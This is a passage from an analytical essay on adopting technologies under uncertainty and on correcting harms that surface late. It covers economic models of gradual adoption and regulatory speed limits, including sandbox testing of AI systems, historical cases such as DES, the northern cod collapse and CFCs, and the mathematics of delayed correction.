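A sector should switch when its gain from the new technology this year exceeds its expected loss from being stuck with it. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the amount it would lose by being stuck. As the chance of a disaster falls and the technology improves, more sectors should switch, beginning with those where misuse would do the least damage. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years, and even the least harmful sector waits about 18 years to switch.

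If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years, partly because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Fast growth also makes a short delay matter less, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. The paper proves that adoption should fall towards zero as the growth rate approaches the rate at which society discounts the future, which is 4% in the example. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on how close the two rates are. The example also starts with a new technology that is no better than the old one, so society loses almost nothing by waiting in the first years.

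Most of the disagreement with Gans comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the disaster arrives, and society learns about it, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. Strictly, under this assumption, a society in which nobody used the technology would learn just as quickly. They defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also say that early adoption may teach people about misuse or safe use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave this to later work.

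Neither model supports the strong version of the argument, because both planners start with a probability of harm and know how large the damage would be. Gans's planner must also know how quickly use will reveal harm, which may be as hard to judge as the harm itself.

### A limit on speed

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning together. What people know depends on the level the technology has reached and on the date, and an increase in either can reveal new information. A harmful side effect might appear only after a technology has been in wide use for years, so neither a quick expansion nor a long wait at small scale would reveal it.

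A firm now makes the decision, and a regulator tries to steer the firm. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and may know far more. It may also be too eager to act, because others bear part of the harm or it takes a large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator sets a maximum level for the technology, which it revises as news arrives, whether from use or from the passage of time. The firm may choose any level up to the maximum without paying tax. The regulator sets the limits by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control and had only its own information.

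In Gans's irreversible example with μ = 0.20, a rule of this form would allow half-scale adoption in the first period. In the second period, it would allow full adoption if there had been no warning, but prevent further growth if there had been one.

Their first theorem is that this rule gives society the best possible guarantee. Each rule is judged by how society would do on average if the firm's way of learning and its preferences were the worst ones possible for that rule, and by this measure no rule beats the speed limit. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator's own best plan, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The harder part of the proof is showing that society never does worse under the speed limit than under that plan. When a firm that is keener on risk than society chooses to stay below the limit, it does so because of what it has learned or expects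 to learn, and society gains from its caution too.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to the rule. Other rules can match the speed limit's guarantee at the outset, for example by adding certain taxes or payments below the limit. But the regulator would later find that it could do better by switching to another rule, and a firm that foresaw this might change its behaviour to influence the switch. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator this reason to switch. It therefore works even if the regulator can't commit to it in advance.

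These results rest on some strong assumptions:

- The level of the technology can never go down, so the regulator can stop its growth but can't remove what is already in place.
- The technology is either good or bad. If it is good, more is always better for society, and if it is bad, more is always worse.
- The firm is at least as well informed as the regulator.
- The firm's payoff is a convex (upward-curving) function of society's, which makes the firm at least as willing to gamble as society is.

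The proof depends mostly on the last two assumptions. A firm that feared lawsuits more than society feared the harm might hold back when expanding would be better, and a limit cannot speed it up. If the regulator knew of a danger that the firm had missed, the firm's choices below the limit would no longer indicate better knowledge.

The guarantee covers the regulator's uncertainty about the firm, but not deep uncertainty about the technology, because the regulator can't work out the limits without a starting probability that the technology is bad and an estimate of the gains and losses at each level. The theorems also don't imply that the limits should be low. If the regulator learns quickly from use and little from waiting, the right limit may allow rapid growth. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

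The model also covers cases where waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, for example by developing a vaccine or passing laws. A bad technology can then become a good one, though this happens, if anything, more slowly at a larger scale. The theorems still hold, with limits that account for this change. Allowing time for safety improvements is a separate reason to go slowly from the need to learn, and it applies even when everyone already knows the danger.

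### What a small trial has to teach

Regulators can sometimes avoid choosing between acting and waiting by testing a technology on a few users. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system at once or test it in a restricted setting called a "sandbox", and then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

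How much this helps depends on how much a small trial reveals. In Gans's model, adopting at a tenth of full scale gives only a one in ten chance of a warning. If a trial of that size were certain to expose any harm, it would be worth 0.65 with irreversible adoption and μ = 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the best plan in the original model. Freeman's planner likewise learned everything from a tiny patch, but the managers that Walters and Holling studied learned very little from small experiments on fish stocks.

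For cases in between, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2026), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, work out how best to build a stake in a project that may be good or bad. An outsider sees only noisy public information. A larger stake brings clearer information; an investor in a start-up, for instance, may gain access to board meetings. Under certain conditions on how fast learning improves with the stake, the investor should increase it gradually, adding more only when confidence in the project reaches a new high. After bad news the investor stops adding but keeps everything already invested, so here too the investor can correct only the next step.

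*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) considers a company choosing between deploying AI fully, running a pilot, and waiting for better models. The analysis leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. Tewari works at a venture capital firm. The pilot teaches the company skills, such as how to prepare its data and check the system's output, that make a later deployment more profitable. Uncertainty about future models makes both piloting and waiting more attractive, so it can't by itself justify piloting over waiting. The pilot beats waiting only if the skills carry over to the full system and are worth more than the pilot costs. Advice to "start small" is therefore incomplete without some reason to think the skills will carry over.

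## Harms that were noticed too late

In Gans's model, any warning arrives before the next decision is due. Premise 2 of the argument assumes that in the real world, too, someone will notice in time if the action is harmful. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 European Environment Agency study, examined hazards such as asbestos and mad cow disease. In its conclusion, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors suspect that officials had long presumed that evidence of harm "would emerge of its own accord and in good time". In many of the cases, years or decades passed between the first credible warning and effective action, and in some, more than a century.

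Even a careful observer can miss a harm. It may appear long after the exposure, or only once a series of small steps has crossed a threshold. Ordinary variation may also hide it, or people may be tracking the wrong measure.

### How many people it takes to notice

Suppose a drug causes a serious illness in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it, and its makers observe 3,000 people. Each person has a 0.9999 chance of escaping, so the chance of seeing at least one case is

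1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

The makers have a nearly three in four chance of seeing no cases. They would have to observe about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If a drug study of about 3,000 people finds no cases of a side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because a rate that high would have produced at least one case 95% of the time. But if ten million people then take the drug, a rate just under that limit would harm almost ten thousand of them.

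Seeing a case is also easier than recognising what caused it. If 1 in 1,000 people get the same illness without the treatment, 3,000 untreated people will have about 3 cases and 3,000 treated people about 3.3. A trial would need more than 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in rates at the usual level of statistical significance. But if the illness is very rare among untreated people, a doctor might become suspicious after a handful of cases.

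All of this assumes that someone is looking for the harm. British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. The government's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. The European Environment Agency recounts that throughout, the government kept citing the absence of evidence when nobody was looking for any.

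### Sleepers and thresholds

Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner criticised Lindblom's method on these grounds in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979). They pointed to "sleeper effects", which appear long after the step that caused them, and "threshold effects", which appear only when the steps add up to a critical amount. In either case, an official who judges each step by its immediate results will draw the wrong conclusion.

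Suppose a lake can absorb 95 tonnes of phosphorus a year, and a council raises the permitted amount from zero by 10 tonnes at a time. The first nine increases have no visible effect, and the tenth turns the lake green. The nine good results show that the limit is at least 90 tonnes but give no reason to think it is above 100. Goodin and Waldner argued that interpreting the results of small steps requires a theory of how the system works, though Lindblom had recommended small steps partly because they reduce the need for theory.

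Incrementalists can fairly reply that a planner who allowed 200 tonnes at once would have crossed the same threshold by much more. If the lake clears when the council withdraws the last increase, the council has found the limit with little harm. Lindblom restated his case that year in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, arguing that nobody can complete the analysis that a comprehensive plan requires, so critics who want a better theory may be asking for something that doesn't exist.

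The reply depends heavily on that "if". Some lakes stay green even after phosphorus falls back below the level that turned them green, and for those lakes overshooting by 5 tonnes may be as bad as overshooting by 50. The reply is also weaker against sleeper effects. If phosphorus takes five years to cause damage and the council raises the limit every year, the council will have approved several more increases before it sees the effect of the tenth. It could pause after each increase for longer than the delay, but it would need some theory to know how long the delay is.

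### DES: a harm in the next generation

The table gives the main dates for a drug, a fishery and a family of industrial chemicals in which the harm became clear late.

| | DES in pregnancy | Northern cod | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1940s | Factory trawlers from the 1950s | About 1930 |
| First warning | 1938, tumours in mice; 1953, no benefit found | Mid-1980s | 1974 |
| Accepted proof | 1971 | 1989 | Late 1980s |
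| Correction | 1971 in the United States | 1992 | Treaty in 1987 |
| Lasting damage | Cancer and infertility in daughters | Stock lowest in 1995, commercial fishery closed until 2024 | Antarctic ozone not expected to recover until about 2066 |

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s because they believed it prevented miscarriage. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues in Chicago published a trial in about 1,600 women, half of whom had taken the drug, and found no benefit. American doctors kept prescribing it for another 18 years.

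In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston reported on eight young women, aged 15 to 22, with a vaginal cancer that doctors had hardly ever seen at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. That year the US drug regulator told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women. The European Environment Agency describes the effect on the next generation as "a complete surprise".

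No monitoring could have shown the cancer much sooner, because the daughters first had to grow up. Later estimates put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters. The Chicago trial would have produced roughly 400 such daughters, so following all of them for twenty years would have given researchers only about a one in three chance of seeing even one case. The Boston doctors noticed the cases because the disease was so unusual.

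Infertility was a much more common harm than the rare cancer, but it was harder to recognise because it has many causes, and few doctors would have thought to ask about a pill the patient's mother took during pregnancy. Robert Hoover and colleagues combined several long-term studies in 2011 and found that about 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with about 16% of unexposed women. Researchers had followed these women only because of the cancer.

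Better use of existing evidence would still have prevented much of the damage. When Yvonne Brackbill and Heinz Berendes reanalysed the 1953 trial in 1978, they found more miscarriages, premature births and newborn deaths among the women who had taken DES. The original investigators had been looking for a benefit. Even without the reanalysis, the trial had found no benefit to weigh against an unknown risk, so premise 1 of the argument had failed 18 years before anyone knew about the cancer.

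### Northern cod: the wrong figure

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). They fell through the 1970s. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, pushed out most foreign trawlers and expected the stock to rebuild.

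Government scientists estimated the stock partly from how much cod the trawlers caught per hour. This figure can stay high while a stock shrinks. If half the fish disappear and the rest crowd into half the area, a crew that knows where to go will catch as much per hour as before. Crews were also getting better equipment and more experience, which helped them catch more per hour. The scientists' own survey boats sampled the whole area, not just the best spots, and their results pointed to a smaller stock, but the assessments gave the trawlers' figures considerable weight.

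Fishers who set traps near the shore could not follow the cod, and their catches fell. In 1986 biologists working for them argued that the official estimates were too high. The department reached a similar conclusion in 1989, and its scientists advised cutting the quota for that year from 266,000 tonnes to about 125,000. The minister set it at 235,000. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and some 30,000 people lost their work.

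In *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (1996), Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire warned that relying on commercial catch rates creates a serious risk of overestimating a stock, and recommended continued spending on independent surveys. Better monitoring would clearly have helped in this case, and much of the monitoring needed already existed. The agency's editors use the term "institutional ignorance" for cases like this, in which someone has the relevant information but the people deciding don't.

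Monitoring might not have prevented the whole collapse, though. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing jumped in the early 1990s, to a rate that would kill more than 90% of the older fish in a year. The sea was extremely cold, and the population of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing, not the cold, caused the cod collapse. Either way, if managers had believed the surveys, there would have been more cod in the water when the bad years came.

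The spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995, three years after the closure. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, after the department revised its assessment method and the level below which it considers the stock to be in serious trouble. By early 2026 the department estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 two years earlier, with a 70% probability that the stock was in its "Healthy Zone". In June it set the next season's commercial quota at 59,000 tonnes, which worried the conservation group Oceans North (2026).

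Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* attributes the better label largely to the changed reference points and denies that the amount of cod has risen meaningfully. The department itself supports the point about reference points, acknowledging that the stock's status has tended to improve by more than the quantity of fish justifies. But the denial of a meaningful rise is hard to reconcile with an estimated increase of 60% in two years.

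That estimate has its own measurement problem, because fishers have been returning fewer tags from marked cod than the growing catch should produce. Taken at face value, the low returns mean boats are catching a smaller share of the stock than the other data imply. The scientists don't know why returns are low, and since 2020 they have left out the tagging data, which are more reassuring than the rest. Their predecessors in the 1980s relied too heavily on the more reassuring figure. The scientists now estimate a 36% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if catches stay at the level authorised for 2025, about 43,000 tonnes a year, and a 44% chance if catches rise to about 64,000 tonnes.

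### CFCs: an early warning and a slow repair

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use around 1930 as refrigerants, and were less hazardous in ordinary use than the substances they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields living things from much of that light. According to the European Environment Agency, nobody had considered the possibility of an ozone hole before 1974, so nobody knew what to monitor.

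A theory warned that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer before anyone had observed the damage, which is the kind of warning Goodin and Waldner would have wanted. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. But the theory predicted a gradual loss of ozone, and the forecasts kept changing. By 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of the eventual global loss to between 2% and 4%.

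British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica the following year. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) identifies man-made chemicals as the hole's primary cause. The early models had left out reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles, which greatly speed up ozone destruction. The researchers who found the hole were taking long-running measurements for other purposes, and the agency's editors call the discovery "essentially serendipitous". An American satellite had also recorded the low ozone values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

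Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Better monitoring might have let them act a few years sooner, but it could not have made the recovery much shorter, because CFCs remain in the air for decades and some for about a century. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The level of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole.

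Even when nobody could have predicted the harm, people could have known that the repair would be slow. Chemists knew from the start that CFCs were new to nature, persisted for a long time and would spread everywhere. The agency's editors argue that people could have deduced from this that any problem would take many years to go away. Someone who can't estimate the probability of harm may therefore still be able to estimate part of the lag.

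Recovery is also expected later than it once was. The 2006 assessment projected that ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would fall to their 1980 level by 2049, and the 2022 assessment moved the date to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the change to causes including revised models, unexpected emissions and leaks from old equipment. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann et al. (2026) put the figure at 3.6% and calculate that this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years. The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* gives the resulting date as about 2073.

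Measurements from a single year can't show whether the correction is working. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. It estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-destroying chemicals as it did in 2000. A government that judged the treaty by the latest hole would have called it a success in 2025 and a failure in 2026. Closer monitoring of emissions would help, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on how to fill gaps in the network of measuring stations.

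### How often the warning was false

The 2001 study was a biased sample because it included only cases in which people had ignored early warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable. The agency returned to the question in a second volume in 2013. In that volume's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and checked each against the current science.

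A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met this standard: the 1976 swine flu in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged some mountain forests. In another third, the science was still unsettled. The rest included scares that regulators never acted on and precautions that created risks of their own.

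In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that an earlier version of this count used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". The share of false alarms also depends on the unsettled cases. If about 29 cases were real and 4 were false, then 12% of the settled cases were false alarms. If all of the roughly 29 unsettled cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted on each of them, the share would rise to just over half. One of Hansen and Tickner's unsettled cases was brain cancer from mobile phones, and a review for the World Health Organization by Ken Karipidis and colleagues (2024) has since found that phones probably do not cause it.

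Most of the 88 cases came from a few critics of regulation, who had good reason to choose strong examples, so it is striking that so few held up, even allowing for Cox's objection. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but their count can't establish that, because nobody has compiled and checked a list of missed warnings in the same way.

The swine flu case is also an example of a harm noticed quickly. American officials feared an epidemic and vaccinated about 45 million people in the autumn of 1976. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in roughly 1 of every 100,000 people who received it. That is a tenth of the rate in the drug example, yet officials suspended the programme after eleven weeks. The paralysis usually began within six weeks of the injection, a period in which only one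 or two people in a million would normally develop it. Because so many people were vaccinated in a single season, doctors had several hundred extra cases to report.

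## Correcting with a delay

The swine flu officials could end most of the harm by stopping the vaccinations, because the paralysis came soon after an injection and did not spread from person to person. Many other harms keep growing while people respond to them, so a correction can fail even when somebody notices the error, finds the cause and acts.

Each of the three parts of lag can cause trouble. With DES, the trouble came from the time for the harm to show, in the cod fishery from the time to decide, and with CFCs from the time for the change to work. The economist Milton Friedman divided the lag of economic policy in much the same way, according to a summary by the Future of Freedom Foundation. In a 1961 article that the research institute AIER excerpts, he added that inertia and politics make officials slow to reverse a policy that has turned out wrong, which lengthens the time to decide.

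### Growth during the lag

Suppose an action starts a harm of size 1, which doubles every 3 days, as an epidemic may in its early weeks. The harm takes 5 days to show, officials take 2 days to decide, and their measure takes another 7 days to work. By then the harm has grown to

2^(14/3) ≈ 25

times its original size. If the lag were 7 days instead of 14, it would have grown only fivefold. Saving three days halves the final harm, whichever part of the lag the saving comes from. Better instruments that detect the harm at half the size also save exactly three days, so a ministry that takes three days longer to decide cancels their whole benefit.

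If a harm doubles every 3 days and would stop growing by itself at 100 times its original size, a correction after 14 days halts it at about 25 times its original size. This prevents three quarters of the harm, so its correctability is 0.75. With a lag of 7 days, correctability is 0.95, and with a lag of 20 days it is zero, because the harm has already reached its ceiling. Anyone who promises to correct within two weeks is therefore also forecasting how fast the harm will grow. If it doubles every 2.7 days, it reaches 36 times its original size after 14 days instead of 25.

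### Why pushing harder does not help

In that example, a single measure ended the growth. Often people can only push against a disturbance and keep adjusting the push as new readings come in. Let x(t) be the distance from where they want to be. Left alone, it grows at rate a. They correct it with strength k, in proportion to what they saw a time τ earlier:

x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − τ).

Without a lag, any k greater than a brings x back to zero. With a lag, the correction must also satisfy a second condition, which Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, use to show how delay defeats control:

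τ < arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

The right-hand side is always less than 1/a. It approaches 1/a as k falls towards a, and shrinks towards zero as k increases. So if aτ is 1 or more, no strength of correction works. A quantity growing at rate a doubles in about 0.69/a, so the lag has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. The table gives the limits for a disturbance that doubles every 3 days.

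| Strength of correction (k) | Longest lag it can tolerate |
|---|---|
| Barely above a | 4.3 days |
| 1.1 times a | 4.1 days |
| 2 times a | 2.6 days |
| 5 times a | 1.2 days |

A rough calculation shows where the limit comes from. While the disturbance is changing slowly, the old reading x(t − τ) is about x(t) − τx′(t). Substituting this into the equation gives

(1 − kτ) x′(t) ≈ −(k − a) x(t).

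The disturbance shrinks if k is greater than a and kτ is less than 1. The correction has to be strong enough to outpace the growth but weak enough not to overshoot because it relies on outdated information. A value of k can meet both conditions only if aτ is less than 1.

When corrections take effect after a delay, people can overreact because what they observe doesn't yet reflect their latest corrections. Suppose a shower is 2 degrees too cold and the water takes three seconds to travel from the tap. Every second, the bather turns the tap enough to correct the whole error they feel. The water is right after three seconds, but two more turns have yet to take effect, and it becomes 4 degrees too hot. The bather corrects this in the same way, and the water becomes 8 degrees too cold. A bather who corrects only a fifth of the error each second gets within a tenth of a degree of the right temperature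 after eight seconds and hardly overshoots.

Someone adjusting a shower can make a small change and wait for its effect because the water doesn't get colder by itself in the meantime. When a disturbance grows on its own, a weak correction can't keep up with the growth and a strong one overshoots. If the delay is long enough, no correction strength avoids both problems.

There are two ways around the limit. One is to withdraw the action altogether, if the harm then stops, as it did with the swine flu vaccine. The harm still grows during the delay, but withdrawal doesn't add an opposing push that could come at the wrong time. The other is to base each correction on a prediction of how things will stand when it takes effect, including the effects of corrections already on their way. Kunisch and Rodrigues design a controller that does this, but it needs a good model of the disturbance. With a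 lag of 14 days and a doubling time of 3 days, the prediction multiplies today's reading, and any error in it, by about 25. Under deep uncertainty, people may have no such model, and they often appeal to correction because they lack one.

### Corrections that arrive out of step

Economic policy usually faces disturbances that come and go rather than grow without limit. Friedman worked out when a correction makes these worse in *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*, an essay from 1951 that he republished in a 1953 collection. Let s_x be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the swings in national income without the policy, s_y the typical size of the policy's own effects, and r the correlation between the two. The variance of income with the policy is

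s_x² + s_y² + 2r s_x s_y.

This is less than s_x², the variance without the policy, only if

r < −s_y / (2s_x).

If the corrections are as large as the disturbances, their correlation with the disturbances has to be below −0.5 for the policy to stabilize income, so pushing in the right direction slightly more often than in the wrong one isn't enough. A full-size correction with a correlation of −0.3 makes the variance of income 40% higher than it would be with no policy, and one with no correlation doubles it.

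The best size for the correction is −r times the size of the disturbance, so a badly timed correction should be small.

| Correlation (r) | Change in variance, full-size correction | Best size, as share of disturbance | Change in variance at best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100% | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | +40% | 0.3 | −9% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −25% |
| −0.7 | −40% | 0.7 | −49% |
| −0.9 | −80% | 0.9 | −81% |

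A lag weakens the correlation. Suppose income follows a regular six-year cycle, and the government offsets each swing in full, but late. An offset less than a year late reduces the variance. At a year and a half the correlation is zero, so no correction helps, whatever its size. At two years the policy triples the variance. Lags of that length are quite possible. Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, a textbook chapter, warns that politicians who use taxes and spending against a recession may be responding to the economy of two or three years ago.

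Friedman favoured a fixed rule that did not try to offset the swings. Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, reply that long lags do not by themselves justify doing less. In their model, each policy change has part of its effect at once and the rest gradually. If that pattern is fixed and known, the government can push hard enough to get the immediate effect it needs, then cancel the later effects as they arrive. Longer lags require a stronger push. In one case, where half of any deviation in output would carry over to the next period, the best policy response is a quarter the size of the change in output if the effects fade quickly, and four times the size of that change if they fade slowly.

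They find that an unpredictable lag does call for restraint. The best policy then responds more weakly to recent changes in output, because these are a poor guide to what is going on. But in their model, a weak enough response still reduces the variance, however long or variable the lag, as long as deviations tend to persist for a while.

That last result supports cautious correction, but it depends on two assumptions. Deviations in Cooper and Fischer's model die away even if the government does nothing, so a small correction only has to speed up the recovery. Some of the correction also works immediately, whereas the shower takes three seconds to respond. Small corrections fail when a harm grows by itself. Before correcting gently, people need to know whether the disturbance will fade or grow, and they may not know this when the action is unprecedented.

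### How people handle delay

These calculations assume that people allow for the lag as well as they can. John Sterman of MIT tested this assumption with the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they fill the orders they receive and place their own with the next link up. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and an unfilled order for a case costs a dollar. The only disturbance to the system is a rise in customer demand from four cases a week to eight, which starts in the fifth week and lasts for the rest of the game.

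*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; a working paper published in *Management Science* in 1989) analyses 11 of 48 games, with 44 players ranging from undergraduates to senior executives. Sterman dropped the other games because of bookkeeping errors, and thinks this slightly biased the sample towards better players. Even so, the teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, while customers wanted eight. Players ran up large backlogs, ordered heavily, and a few weeks later had far more beer than they could sell.

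Sterman found that one rule explained about 70% of the variation in the players' orders. They ordered what they expected to sell, plus part of the gap between the stock they wanted and the stock they had, less some allowance for beer already on order. On average they counted only 34% of that beer. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

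One factory manager, who completely ignored the beer on order, ordered up to 50 cases a week and ended up with 69 in stock. Another faced wilder swings in demand but counted everything on order, and this player's orders fell back before the backlog peaked. The best settings for the rule were to correct the whole gap every week and count all the beer on order. Strong correction can therefore be safe for someone who keeps track of the corrections already under way, as with the predictive controller, but it wasn't safe for most of the players.

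The players also did not realise what had gone wrong. Afterwards, most of them sketched customer demand as having soared and then collapsed, and some refused to believe the true figures. They often suggested better forecasting for next time, although a perfect forecast would not have helped a player who forgot what was on order. Someone who promises to learn from the results has to recognise which of them their own actions caused.

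Players of the game lack a lot of information and have to decide quickly, so it may exaggerate the problem. A second experiment, reported in Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), removed both difficulties. Its 49 participants, who included economists and company presidents, managed investment for an entire industry. They had no time limit and could see every figure they might want except future customer orders. Those orders rose once, from 450 to 500 units, and then stayed there. The best response restored the balance between capacity and demand within five periods, but only four people restored it at all in the 36 periods of the experiment. The average gap between capacity and demand was 31 times the best possible, or about 23 times without one disastrous game. Even the best player's gap was four times the best possible.

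In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), Mark Paich and Sterman had people repeat a task about launching a new product, and varied how strongly their decisions fed back on the market. The players improved with practice, but stronger feedback reduced their performance as much after practice as before.

All of these are laboratory games with small stakes. Sterman does not think real managers forget what they have ordered. The likelier problem in a real economy is that each firm doesn't know what its competitors have on order. Markets with long delays and many separate investors, such as commercial construction, tend to swing between shortage and glut. A country with several agencies responding to the same harm could have the same trouble.

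### Waiting to see

Delay can also mislead people about when they need to begin. In surveys from the early 2000s, most Americans considered climate change a serious risk but thought large cuts in emissions could wait for more evidence of harm. Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney suspected that people believed the damage could be reversed quickly once it appeared. In a study published in 2007, they asked 212 graduate students at MIT what would have to happen to emissions for the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to level off.

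Emissions were then about twice as large as the amount that oceans and plants removed, as in a bath where the tap runs twice as fast as the drain. Turning the tap down by a quarter slows the rise in the water but doesn't stop it. Yet 84% of the students gave answers in which the amount in the air stopped rising while emissions still exceeded removals. Many seem to have assumed that the amount in the air follows emissions and levels off when they do, which makes waiting look much safer than it is.

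The 84% figure is probably too high as an estimate of how many people cannot understand accumulation. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports that, among 277 people aged 18 to 75, slight changes to the format of the problem greatly reduced errors, whatever the problem was about. The subject may matter too: when other experimenters recast the climate problem as one about managing debt, use of the mistaken rule fell by 44%. Group discussion and practice on a climate simulator have also helped. The study that produced the 84% figure also didn't establish that this mistake is why people prefer to wait. They may prefer it because of the cost of acting. The supply-chain results aren't open to the same doubt about how a question was presented, since those players lost money through their own decisions.

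### Crediting the wrong action

A person can know that there is a delay and still be wrong about its length. *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags* (Li and Pei, 2020) models someone who chooses an action in each period, sees a result, and revises their beliefs by the rules of probability. The person thinks the result comes from the current action, but it comes from an earlier one, such as the action taken one period before.

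The mistake does damage when the person keeps switching actions, but no lasting damage if they settle on one, because this period's action is then the same as the last one's. For example, a shop that advertises every other month, and whose advertisements raise sales a month later, will see its sales rise in the months without advertisements and conclude that advertising puts customers off.

With the right belief about the lag, the person would almost certainly settle on the best action permanently. Li and Pei prove that with the wrong belief, the share of periods in which the person takes the best action can be arbitrarily close to zero. In their main example, the person has two actions, and the results of taking either one make the other look better. The person switches back and forth forever, and each switch produces more misleading evidence. This happens only when the results follow particular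 patterns and the person initially gives the truth little weight. But the person in the model ignores no evidence and has no stake in past decisions, so open-mindedness and willingness to change course are not enough to prevent it.

A policymaker can also exploit the mistake. Li and Pei consider one who knows the true lag and wants a reform that the public can veto. By alternating the reform with the old policy, the policymaker can get the public to credit each policy with the other's results. If the evidence is confusing enough, this has some chance of winning the public's lasting support, even for a reform that is bad for them.

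Li and Pei use a real case from the pandemic. The US state of Georgia began to reopen its economy in late April 2020. On 23 May the governor announced that the number of patients in hospital had fallen by 30% since the reopening began, and many people concluded that reopening was safe. Cases in Georgia and other states that had reopened began to surge in late June. Anyone who expected the effects of reopening to show within three weeks had credited it with results that were due more to the lockdown.

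People can also prevent this mistake by pausing between steps for longer than the delay, as the council with the lake might. But this is safe only when the possible harm is steady or grows slowly. A harm that doubles every three days grows 128-fold in three weeks.

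## Effects that cannot be undone

Pausing between steps protects people only if they can still undo an effect after seeing it. Sometimes they notice a harm early, agree on its cause and stop the action at once, yet most of the harm continues. In such cases, premise 4 of the argument fails even though premises 2 and 3 hold.

### How much would remain

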